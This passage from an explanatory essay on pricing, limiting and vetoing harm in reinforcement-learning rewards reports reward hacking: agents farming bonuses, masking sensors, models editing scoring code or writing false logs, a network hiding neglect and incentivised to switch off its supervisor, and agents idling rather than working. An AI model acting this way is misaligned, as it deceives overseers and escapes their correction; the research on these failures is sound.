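Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a continuous penalty for danger, such as one that grows as the time to a likely collision shrinks. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds such a penalty, based on the positions and movements of nearby vehicles. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several similar reward terms, including small bonuses for each moment without a collision.

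Dangerous moments are much more common than crashes, so these terms give the agent more to learn from, just as penalising every unchecked deletion does in the disk-space example. But they also reward a way of driving instead of a result, which Knox and colleagues warn can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

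### What happens when the price rises

If the penalty for harm is too small, the obvious remedy is to give it a larger weight. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated report from Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, describes what happened when agents trained with a range of weights. The tests used SafeLife, a collection of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the agents had to complete tasks without disrupting existing patterns of cells.

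In the first task, the agent had to create new patterns with existing ones in the way. Agents could get moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but none managed both. The report also gave each agent a combined score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Here length is the number of steps taken. Every agent had a negative score, which is worse than the score for doing nothing. According to the report, a safe agent may have to leave this task half finished.

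Removing patterns was easier, and agents usually earned high rewards and positive combined scores. The exact weight made little difference while it was well below about 0.35. Above that level, reward fell quickly and side effects soon dropped to nearly zero because the agent gave up on the task, leaving no useful middle setting.

Weighted sums can produce this kind of jump even when training works perfectly. Suppose a careless policy earns 10 points and does 1 unit of harm, a compromise earns 4 points and does half a unit, and an idle policy earns nothing and does no harm. With a weight of w on harm, they score 10 − w, 4 − w/2 and 0. The careless policy scores highest when w is below 10, and the idle one when w is above 10. The compromise never scores highest, because it avoids only half of the harm and would have to earn more than 5 points to beat both of the others at some weight.

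This can't be the whole explanation for SafeLife, though. As the weight rose, the agents' reward fell before their side effects did, so some agents were worse on both measures than agents trained with a smaller weight. A policy like that cannot have the highest score at any positive weight, so training had failed to find the best one.

The agents found the navigation task even harder to do safely. They only had to reach an exit, but the world contained green patterns, which were fragile, and yellow patterns, which soon recovered from any disturbance. Larger penalty weights tended to reduce side effects but did not make them small, and no agent reliably learned to travel through the yellow patterns and avoid the green ones. Changing the discount factor made little difference to the combined score. The penalty already favoured the safer route, so raising it further was unlikely to help. The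 agents needed a better way to learn to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

### Counting losses more heavily than gains

A weighted sum treats every unit of harm alike, so the tenth unit costs as much as the first. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, replaced these straight lines with curves. Their best-performing function, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms the value of each objective before adding the results:

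f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

A gain of 1 counts as 0.69 and a gain of 3 as 1.39, while a loss of 1 counts as −1.72 and a loss of 3 as −19.1. Each further gain therefore matters less, and each further loss matters more. Smith and colleagues wanted to protect the worst-performing objective without ignoring the others.

SFELLA can choose compromises that a weighted sum misses. If each unit of harm counts as a loss of 1, the careless policy above scores 0.68, the compromise 0.96 and the idle policy 0. The compromise scores highest because it avoids the half of the harm that would lower the score more, while the reward it gives up would have added relatively little.

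In the disk-space example, SFELLA makes checking worthwhile at a much lower penalty. Smith and colleagues applied the function to the agent's estimates of its average reward for each objective. Suppose a deletion takes one step, so the efficiency reward is 9 without the check and 8 with it. Losing that point reduces the transformed efficiency reward by only 0.105, so a penalty of about 2 is enough to outweigh it. But the threshold rises to about 20 if the risk falls to 0.5%, and to slightly more than 20 if a step costs 5. SFELLA makes the agent more cautious overall, but a penalty tuned in one setting can still fail in another.

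Smith and colleagues tested the function on four small grid tasks, with 5,000 attempts per run and 100 runs of each condition. In one task, BreakableBottles, an agent has to deliver two bottles. It can carry both at once, but then it may drop and break one. A hidden score deducts 50 points for each bottle left on the ground.

On this task, SFELLA learned faster than a method that first brings safety up to a set threshold and then maximises task reward. The other method had caught up by the end of training. Faster learning still matters if the agent trains in the real world, because it breaks bottles while it learns.

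The function can also include a scaling factor c, which multiplies each objective before the transformation. Smith and colleagues left it at 1 and suggested that people could set it or an agent could learn it. It works much like the weight in an ordinary weighted sum, so a developer who uses SFELLA still has to decide how many lost files are as bad as one wasted hour.

### Raising the weight under uncertainty

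Another approach makes the agent more cautious when it knows less. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) models how fear might help people and animals explore safely. One part of the model learns the combined rewards and punishments that follow each action. A second, "Pavlovian" part learns only about punishments and pushes the agent to withdraw from places where it expects them. A weight, ω, sets how much this fear affects the agent's choices.

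In Mahajan and colleagues' main simulation, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 1 point and lost 0.1 points for each painful square. One move in ten went wrong at random. The researchers compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 over 1,000 attempts. Increasing the weight to 0.5 reduced total pain but made the agent slower to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures because it lost track of the goal and kept wandering around the grid.

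They then let ω depend on a running average of how far outcomes differed from the agent's predictions. Fear was strong early on, when the agent was often surprised, and weakened as the world became more predictable. This agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because the random moves kept some outcomes unpredictable.

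In another simulation, an agent could collect 0.1 points on one side of a maze or 1 point on the other, but reaching the larger reward meant crossing painful squares that took away at least 0.5 points. As the fixed weight on avoiding pain increased, the agent learned less about the route to the larger reward. Avoiding the immediate pain meant giving up a gain that would have more than made up for it.

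Mahajan and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment in which people decided whether to approach or withdraw from objects that might give them a mild electric shock. The model with flexible fear best explained their choices and reaction times. The experiment is evidence about human behaviour, and the grid simulations are very different from training a language model.

Surprise is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If each unchecked deletion has a 0.5% risk of destroying the only copy of something, an agent has about a 61% chance of making 100 such deletions without losing anything. Its predictions would then look accurate and it would become less cautious, even though the risk had not changed. An uncertainty-dependent weight for this kind of harm would need an estimate of what the agent has not yet seen, which its own prediction errors cannot provide.

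### Whether harm can have a price

The main argument for pricing harm is that any useful system carries some risk. A self-driving car can avoid every collision on the road only by staying parked, so developers who let it drive accept some chance of injury in exchange for getting people to their destinations. A developer who leaves out a $1 precaution that would lower the chance of a death by one in a million has implicitly valued preventing that death at less than $1 million.

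Writing the price down also lets other people check it. Knox and colleagues got the rewards' terms and weights from the papers and their authors, so they could show that seven rewards favoured a crash over staying parked. Presumably none of the researchers who designed those rewards thought a crash was better. Learned rewards have no list of weights to read, but Knox and colleagues suggest that the same comparisons could partly test them too.

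They also propose expressing every effect in money, so that developers can add them up without inventing a weight for each one. Governments already do something similar with the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, so reducing one person's risk by one in a million was worth $11.60.

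A price that reflects the actual value of what might be lost can also work across different settings. Suppose that losing a file costs its owner $50 and each step costs one cent. The file is then worth 5,000 steps, so the agent should spend one step checking for a backup whenever the risk of loss is above 1 in 5,000. The same price would lead it to check whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%. If steps became five times as expensive, the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the agent would still check in both cases.

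Such prices are hard to determine even for ordinary effects of driving. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, time lost in court and sometimes prison. Late braking may frighten passengers who were never in danger. The harms also fall on different people. If developers add up everyone's gains and losses, a large enough profit for a car's owner can cancel out an injury to a pedestrian who gets nothing in return.

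A stronger objection to pricing is that some harms have no acceptable price. Smith and colleagues say that people cannot determine an exact conversion rate between different moral values. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one makes up for the other. Their examples include damage that an agent can never overcome and death before the agent can benefit from what it learned.

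An ordinary sum of rewards partly accounts for an agent's own destruction, because a destroyed agent earns nothing afterwards. But an agent that kills someone else can keep earning rewards, so any reluctance to kill has to come from the penalty assigned to that harm.

A single price for harm works poorly when the harm is certain. A weighted sum counts one certain death the same as a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of a million trips. Most people accept the small risk as part of driving, but they would not let a car run someone over, however large the payment. At a price of $11.6 million per death, killing a person to gain $12 million would raise the total score. Raising the price a thousandfold would prevent this trade, but a one-in-a-million risk would then cost $11,600, and the car would hardly ever make a trip.

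Curved weights reduce this conflict but don't remove it. With SFELLA, a gain of about 194 million points offsets a loss of 3, and a larger gain outweighs it. Pricing therefore works best for small risks that come with useful activities, and for losses that people can repair or compensate for. For deliberate killing, developers need a rule that no gain in efficiency can override.

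## Setting a limit on harm or ranking protection first

Instead of choosing a price for harm, developers can choose how much harm they will accept and let training find the price. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this the standard approach to safety in reinforcement learning. Its mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds a separate cost function for harm and a limit on it:

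maximise E(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

Here E(π) is the average efficiency reward that a policy π earns per rollout, H(π) is the average harm it does, and d is the limit. A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. It moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

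L(π, λ) = E(π) − λ × (H(π) − d)

In a game version of this problem, one player picks the policy to make L large, and an opponent then picks λ to make L small. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, raising λ cannot lower L, so the opponent sets λ to zero and L equals the efficiency reward. The first player therefore does best with the policy that earns the most efficiency reward within the limit.

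Training alternates between the two players. While λ stays still, the policy takes an ordinary learning step on the efficiency reward minus λ times the harm. (The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy.) Then λ takes a step that lowers L. Raising λ by 1 changes L by −(H(π) − d), so the step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (H(π) − d))

where η sets the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy does too much harm and falls when there is room to spare. If η is zero it never moves, and the method becomes a weighted sum with a fixed weight.

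Suppose the user of the disk-space agent accepts up to a 1% chance of losing an only copy. An agent that checks with probability q earns 9 − q points on average and destroys an only copy in 5% × (1 − q) of deletions. It must check at least 80% of the time to meet the limit, and more checking loses points, so the best policy checks exactly 80% of the time. The multiplier λ for this policy is 20, the same threshold as for a fixed penalty, so the agent would never check with λ below 20 and always check with λ above it. If the agent lost 5 points per step instead of 1, the multiplier would rise to 100 and the agent would still check 80% of the time, whereas with a fixed penalty of 50 it would stop checking.

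Training may not settle on that policy, though. Suppose η = 10, λ starts at zero, and the policy is always optimal for the current λ. At first the agent never checks. Its losses are four percentage points above the limit, so each update adds 0.4 to λ, which reaches 20 after 50 updates. Once λ passes 20, the agent always checks, and each update subtracts 0.1 until λ drops below 20 and the agent stops checking. It spends about four updates checking for every one without, so over a long run it checks 80% of the time. But at any moment it checks either always or never, and a developer who stops training while λ is below 20 gets an agent that never checks. Real policies change more gradually, but they can also swing back and forth.

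### What a limit on the average allows

Even a policy that meets the limit exactly leaves avoidable losses. In 1,000 deletions, the agent skips the check 200 times and destroys about ten files that had no other copy. It could have saved all of them with 200 more steps. The limit also doesn't control who bears the losses. If five users delete the same number of files, the agent could check every time for four of them and never for the fifth, and still meet the limit. The fifth user would face a 5% risk at every deletion.

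A limit on average harm can favour recklessness. The careless, compromise and idle policies from the previous section earn 10, 4 and 0 points and do 1, 0.5 and 0 units of harm. A limit of half a unit permits the compromise, but it also permits an agent that tosses a coin before each job and is careless on heads and idle on tails. That agent also does half a unit of harm on average, and it earns 5 points on average, compared with 4 for the compromise.

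Developers can set stricter limits. Ray and colleagues mention a cap on the probability that the total harm in a rollout exceeds some amount, a cap that applies in every state, and a cap on the average harm in the worst rollouts. In the disk-space example, if the last kind of cap allows at most 1% of the worst 5% of deletions to destroy an only copy, the agent has to check 99% of the time instead of 80%.

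A limit on harm doesn't make up for mistakes in the rest of the reward. Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) show this in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* with a robot that crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. Some squares can end the attempt in an unsafe state, and the researchers set a very loose limit that allowed this in up to 90% of attempts. When an unsafe ending earned 0 points, the best-scoring policy took a route that ended unsafely in about 88% of attempts, because ending early avoided further losses. With a penalty of 100, it took a long detour with no risk. It took the route the researchers wanted, which had a 10% risk, only when they set the penalty to 10. They conclude that a designer would have to know the best policy in advance to choose that number. Their remedy is to leave the reward for unsafe endings out of the calculation and control the risk through the limit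 alone.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues were mainly concerned with agents that learn by trial and error in the real world, where they can do damage before training ends. They objected to fixed penalties because developers cannot work out before training which penalty weight will produce the level of safety they want, and because a weight that produces a safe final policy may still allow a lot of harm during training. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the set of test environments that came with the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a constraint, developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

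Safety Gym combined three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty to make 18 environments. The robot had to get through a cluttered space, and running into the clutter counted as harm. The layout changed at the start of every attempt, so the robot couldn't memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's task performance and harm, and the average harm throughout training.

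Agents trained without constraints often behaved unsafely, which showed that the tasks involved a real trade-off. The researchers compared the Lagrangian method with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update and is designed to keep every update within the limit. To their surprise, CPO did worse, which contradicted an earlier result. They thought the hardest environments might be too hard for the algorithms of the time.

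*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) says that approximation errors cause CPO's failures to meet its limits in complicated environments. It adds that Lagrangian methods become safe only in the long run. The disk-space agent above, for example, makes its first check after 50 updates. These tests are now mostly of historical interest. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) has since extended the collection with more robots, tasks and algorithms, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

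Critics had argued that constraints only move the problem, because a developer who can write a faulty reward can also write a faulty cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also expect cost functions to transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. Their experiments did not test this conjecture about transfer.

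### Constraints against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the case for constraints from reinforcement learning to deep learning in general. They accept penalties for mild preferences but argue against using a fixed penalty for something a model must do, such as staying below a set rate of unsafe responses.

One of their arguments is that, for some problems, no fixed penalty leads to the best permitted solution. Their example is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε. The solution is where sin(x) equals ε. With a penalty, the problem becomes to minimise cos(x) + c × sin(x), and the minimum is always at an end of the range. If c is below 1, it is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos(x).

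This argument is weaker in reinforcement learning because a policy can act at random. Whenever a weighted sum misses a compromise, some random mix of other policies does at least as well on average, as the coin-tossing agent did. The argument still applies if developers want an agent that behaves consistently, but then a limit on average harm is not strict enough.

The practical argument is stronger. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and the average was always either at most 54% or at least 75%. The Lagrangian method needs a step size instead of a penalty weight, and it reached the target with 15 of the same 20 values. It was also 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search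 might have found a good penalty, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another task, finding an acceptable penalty took seven runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one. Updating the Lagrange multiplier added about 5% to the training time in one experiment and less than 2% in another.

They also argue that limits make developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also allows more harm, but it looks like routine tuning.

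Ramirez and colleagues raise several objections to their own view. Estimates of harm from small batches of data are noisy, so the multiplier can swing or even diverge. Damping the updates helps, but it adds settings that developers must tune. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also lists difficult tuning as a drawback of the Lagrangian method. A model can also meet a limit in training but break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that penalties suffer from the same noise and generalise no better.

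That answer is fair as a comparison, but it doesn't help a developer whose agent has to work somewhere new. The disk-space agent that checks 80% of the time meets its 1% limit on a computer where 5% of unchecked deletions destroy the only copy of a file. On a computer where 20% of unchecked deletions do so, the same agent destroys the only copy in 4% of all deletions. During training, the multiplier would have risen in response, but it stops adjusting when training ends.

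### Strict priority and thresholds

When harm is limited, any amount below the limit is acceptable. Under strict priority, the agent must minimize harm, and efficiency only decides between equally safe policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also define a milder ranking, thresholded priority, which adds a tolerance for harm. If a policy exceeds the tolerance, any policy that does less harm ranks above it. Among policies within the tolerance, only the efficiency reward counts.

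With an accurate check, strict priority works well in the disk-space example. Every policy that always checks does no harm, and the efficiency reward then favours the one with the fewest steps. But if each check misses one danger in ten, and repeated checks fail independently, each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The last column of this table shows how large the penalty for a lost file must be before a weighted sum would also favour making that check.

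| Checks | Remaining risk | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 0.5% | 22 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 222 |
| 3 | 0.005% | 2,222 |

An agent that ranks protection strictly first never stops checking, because every check lowers the risk a little and no number of extra steps can outweigh that. If it is free to decline the job, it will, since leaving every file alone involves no risk. If the agent instead tolerates a 0.1% risk on each deletion, it stops after two checks and deletes the file.

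With a tolerance of 0.1%, an agent facing a 0.11% risk of harm would take a thousand extra steps to reduce it to 0.1%, but not one more to reduce it to zero. Developers can soften this effect by also penalizing harm below the tolerance.

### Rankings that one reward cannot express

Strict priority violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, a basic assumption behind averaging rewards. The axiom holds that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Let A be deleting the file in one step with no loss, B deleting it in two steps with no loss, and C deleting it in one step and destroying the only copy. Under strict priority, A is better than B, but any gamble with even a tiny chance of C is worse than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. If losing the file instead carries a penalty equal to P extra steps, the gamble is as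 good as B when the chance of C is 1/P.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single reward depending only on the current state and action can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. This rules out strict and thresholded priority, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy already meets. It also rules out curved functions of average rewards, such as Smith and colleagues' SFELLA. Vamplew and colleagues argue more broadly for keeping several rewards separate in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022).

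Defenders of a single reward can appeal to the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which holds that rewards can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes. They can also reply that a reward only needs to rank the right policy first and doesn't have to rank the others correctly. Skalse and Abate concede that some reward can always do this for a policy that makes one fixed choice in each state. In the disk-space example with an accurate check, a penalty of 21 leads to constant checking, just as strict priority does. But no single reward can make the policy that checks 80% of the time the only best one. At a penalty of 20, that policy ties for best with always checking and never checking.

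Skalse and Abate answer that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. That is true, but strict priority doesn't always rank them better. Suppose one agent checks 90% of the time, and another checks 91% of the time but wastes ten more steps on every job. Strict priority ranks the second higher because it loses, on average, one fewer file per 2,000 deletions. At a penalty of 21, that is worth about a hundredth of a point per deletion, so a user might reasonably prefer the first agent.

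An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is also hard to express as a reward, because it requires the agent to keep an option open whether or not it ever uses it. In a known environment, developers can write such a reward by working out every state from which the agent can return. But Skalse and Abate show that no single ordinary reward expresses the instruction correctly in every environment. The side-effect measures proposed by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues therefore have to estimate which options remain open.

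### When a penalty is large enough

A very large penalty for harm can still work like a strict priority on protection if the agent's possible gain from doing harm is limited. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (preprint, November 2026), Balogh calculates how large the penalty must be. He takes up Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts. Balogh argues that a machine has to learn care before it can provide it, so he has one neural network, the "mother", train another, the "child", and then removes the mother.

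The child acts in a small simulated world. At each step there is a 50% chance that someone asks for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The water may be poisoned, in which case the child can take a step to replace it. It can also work on its own task, or on a faster version that earns 1 point more but uses up the time left to help. Serving clean water to the person who asked earns R, which Balogh sets at 3 points. He counts both missing a request and giving someone poisoned water as harms, and treats the second as more serious.

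Suppose that harming someone incurs a penalty of c, and that the child has to choose between serving a request and doing its own task for r points. Ignoring the request is then worth r − c and serving it is worth R, so the child prefers harm once

r > R + c

Any fixed penalty fails if the task reward is large enough. With R at 3, for example, a penalty of 10 fails once the task is worth more than 13 points, and a penalty of 1,000 fails once it is worth more than 1,003.

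If all the child's values for its actions lie within M of zero, a finite penalty is enough provided that

c > 2M

In the worst case, the best permitted action is worth −M and a forbidden one is worth M before the penalty c. The forbidden action scores M − c, which is below −M only if c is more than 2M. With values between −50 and 50, the penalty has to exceed 100. This assumes that the penalty applies every time the child takes a forbidden action. If the disk-space agent were penalized only when a file was lost, which happens in 5% of unchecked deletions, the penalty for each loss would have to exceed 2,000 to give the same guarantee.

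Balogh also tried reducing the value of harmful actions by a fixed proportion. This fails too, because even if the child counts only 1% of a harmful action's value, a one-off reward of about 3,400 points is enough to make the action worthwhile.

### A veto that looks ahead

Balogh's solution is a veto based on each action's acceptability score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. Its own reward decides only between the permitted actions, so a larger reward cannot make a forbidden action available. This is thresholded priority applied to each action separately, so safe behaviour in one case cannot make up for harm in another. Balogh also cites work by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein that puts the task first. Their agent reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing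 more than a set amount of task performance.

The score has to account for what happens later. Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to serve a request. If it spends one on its own task, nobody is harmed immediately, but on the last step it will have to give poisoned water or miss the request. The score is therefore based on the worst harm that could still occur if the child makes the best choices from then on and chance events go as badly as possible. An action that guarantees no harm scores 1, one that can lead to a missed request scores 0.2, and one that can lead to poisoning scores 0. In this example, only replacing the water passes the veto.

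The child learns these scores from what happens to the people who ask for water, separately from its own reward. In one test, Balogh removed the mother and raised the task reward from 2 to 60 while the child kept learning. Harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum in all five runs.

In another test, Balogh added a second world in which the child answers requests by speaking and one word is harmful. He then trained three networks further to make their internal representations of harmful and harmless speech more alike. A protective rule accepted an update only if the network could still make every required judgement by a set margin. Otherwise it tried a smaller update or rejected the change. In one run it rejected 72 of 120 updates completely.

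The final test started each of the three networks in 162 situations, for a total of 486 episodes, 270 of them in the speech world. The networks completed all 270 speech episodes without the harmful word and did no avoidable harm in any of the 486. In 54 of the water episodes, some harm was unavoidable, and the networks missed the request instead of giving poisoned water. A veto that considered only immediate harm allowed 18 avoidable missed requests in the 162 situations. Without any veto, all 90 speech situations ended in harm. The forward-looking veto lowered the average task return to 22.7, from 68.7 without a veto.

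These episodes lasted at most two actions and covered every starting situation with an open request in worlds of two to four people. Balogh's theorem guarantees correct choices as long as the network keeps its initial judgements, all of which he supplied from an exact model of each world. The perfect score therefore confirms that the implementation works, but it is weak evidence about situations that nobody has described in advance.

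An earlier test, which Balogh had preregistered, failed by its own criteria, one of which required less harm than the unavoidable minimum. When Balogh counted only avoidable harm, which he acknowledges doing after seeing the results, four of the five runs did none. The fifth kept missing requests because its scores covered only immediate harm.

The veto also fails if its scores come from a bad source. Scores for missed requests drift above the threshold if 37.5% of the training signal comes from a source that always reports that everything is fine. When Balogh gave the child a way to hide its neglect, a version that learned from reports used it at almost every step. It reported no harm but caused 22 times the unavoidable level. A version that learned from people's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. The veto doesn't protect the supervisor either. While the mother was still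 present, the child had an incentive to switch her off whenever serving a request earned less than about 82% as much as a step of its own task.

The main limitation is that Balogh described the world completely in advance. The child receives each situation in the water world as one of 27 fixed roles, which record facts such as the state of the water and the time left. When Balogh allowed two people to ask at once, these roles no longer held enough information. With two steps left, a step of the child's own task still counted as safe, although the one remaining step could not serve both people. A language model would have to recognise needs and dangers from ordinary text, and Balogh did not test one. The preprint also has a single author, who used AI tools to help with the writing, code and mathematics.

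### Learning behind a veto

A veto that operates during training prevents harm while the agent learns, but it can stop the agent from learning to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies vetoes that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a robot may turn its wheels by at most 10 degrees. Whether it proposes 15 degrees or 40, the veto changes the turn to 10 and the robot earns the same reward, so it gets no sign that 15 was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

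Aliasing occurs when the veto replaces different proposals with the same action, and how much it matters depends on where developers put the veto. They can treat the veto as part of the environment, so that the policy proposes an action and observes the resulting reward. Or they can build it into the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the final action. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more damage in the second design. If the veto replaces proposals of 40 and 39 degrees with the same action, moving from one to the other changes nothing, so the learning signal in that direction is zero. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the one the veto allows. With suitable penalties, the second design worked as well as the first or better in a range of environments.

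The disk-space agent would have the same problem. If a veto adds a check to every unchecked deletion, all eight attempts in a group take the same steps and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the attempts in which the agent checked on its own. If developers later remove the veto, the agent may skip checks as often as it did before training. A small penalty each time the veto adds a check would fix this, and setting the penalty too low can't cause harm while the veto is in place.

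Balogh's experiments support the same conclusion. When the mother only corrected the child's mistakes, the people got their water but the child did not learn to bring it. When she also ended the child's attempt, so that it earned nothing more, the child learned after very few mistakes. The veto was still necessary even with good training. In a version of the pre-registered test without a veto, three of the five children were still giving people poisoned water late in training, although their acceptability scores correctly marked it as harmful.

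## How a reward for protection goes wrong

Weights, limits, rankings and vetoes all need a measure of harm or protection. An agent trained on a faulty measure can score well without protecting anyone. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Even an accurate measure may not make an agent protective if the harm is too rare to show up in training.

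### Farming the bonus

Suppose developers give the disk-space agent 2 points for each backup check, minus the usual 1 point per step. The agent now gains a point from every check, even of a file it has already checked. With a limit of 100 steps, its best policy is to check 99 times and then delete the file, which earns 108 points, compared with 10 for checking once and deleting. With no step limit and a discount factor above about 0.89, endless checking is worth more than the 9 points for deleting, so the agent never finishes the job.

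In one of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the race. It can earn as much by moving back and forth on one tile as by sailing around the track. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a similar failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

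A bonus for removing danger has a worse flaw, because the agent can create the danger itself. Suppose the agent earns 5 points for backing up any file that has no backup. It can delete an existing backup and make a new one, gaining 3 points after losing one for each of the two steps. It can repeat this for as long as the attempt lasts, each time briefly leaving the user with a single copy. Paying the bonus only once per file doesn't solve the problem, since the agent can create junk files and back those up.

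The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's lecture slides explain. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives a bonus or penalty for each change in potential:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose γ, the discount factor, is 1 and the potential is −5 for each file without a backup. Making a backup still earns 5 points, but deleting one now loses 5, so an agent that deletes and remakes a backup ends up 2 points behind because of the step penalty. Creating a junk file also loses 5 points, which the agent gets back only by backing up the file.

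Klassen's example has four positions in a row, with a goal worth 100 points at the end and a loss of 1 point per move. If every forward move earns an extra 3 points, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the positions are instead assigned potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the bonus is the change in potential, the step back loses 3 extra points. The round trip then scores −2, the same as with no bonus.

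The same cancellation happens along any path. Adding up the discounted bonuses over T steps gives

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the attempt ends, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that the ordering of all the other policies stays the same too. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any bonus that doesn't have this form can make a worse policy come out on top, apart from simply rescaling the original reward.

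This guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot make an unprotective reward protective. Suppose the disk-space agent's potential rises from 0 to 2 when it checks for a backup and returns to 0 when the job ends. The agent earns 2 points for the check but loses them with the deletion that ends the job, so checking still loses a point overall. With or without shaping, the best policy is to skip the check if lost files carry no penalty, and to check if the penalty is above 20. In the second case, shaping can at most help the agent learn to check sooner.

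Developers can keep the protection against loops and still reward safety by leaving out the final reset. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to talk to simulated dementia patients. After each turn, a set of rules rated the patient's distress from 0 to 3, and the model's reward was the drop in distress since the previous turn, so a model that upsets a patient and then calms them back down to the same level gains nothing overall.

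Song and colleagues cite the theorem but do not reset the potential at the end, so the rewards add up to the patient's distress at the start minus the distress at the end. A conversation that leaves the patient calmer therefore earns more, which would not happen with the reset. They also convert the rewards to ranks before training, so the cancellation is only approximate. Without the reset, it matters what the potential measures. If it measures the remaining danger as a negative number, it can never rise above zero. But if it counts precautions, such as the number of files with backups, the agent can raise it forever by creating more files and backing them up.

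### Rewarding the signs of protection

Potentials don't help if the agent can change the measurement without changing the danger. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered, and it earns the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

Developers run a similar risk when they reward a language model for giving a warning or writing "backup verified" in a log. These signs are easy to detect, and in a careful person's work they usually accompany real protection. But writing the log entry takes less effort than checking the backup. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some recent models working on software tasks had modified the scoring code or copied a stored reference answer. An agent with that much access could also write a false log entry.

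*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes controlled experiments on how this happens in training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Three leading models from different companies then checked the grades.

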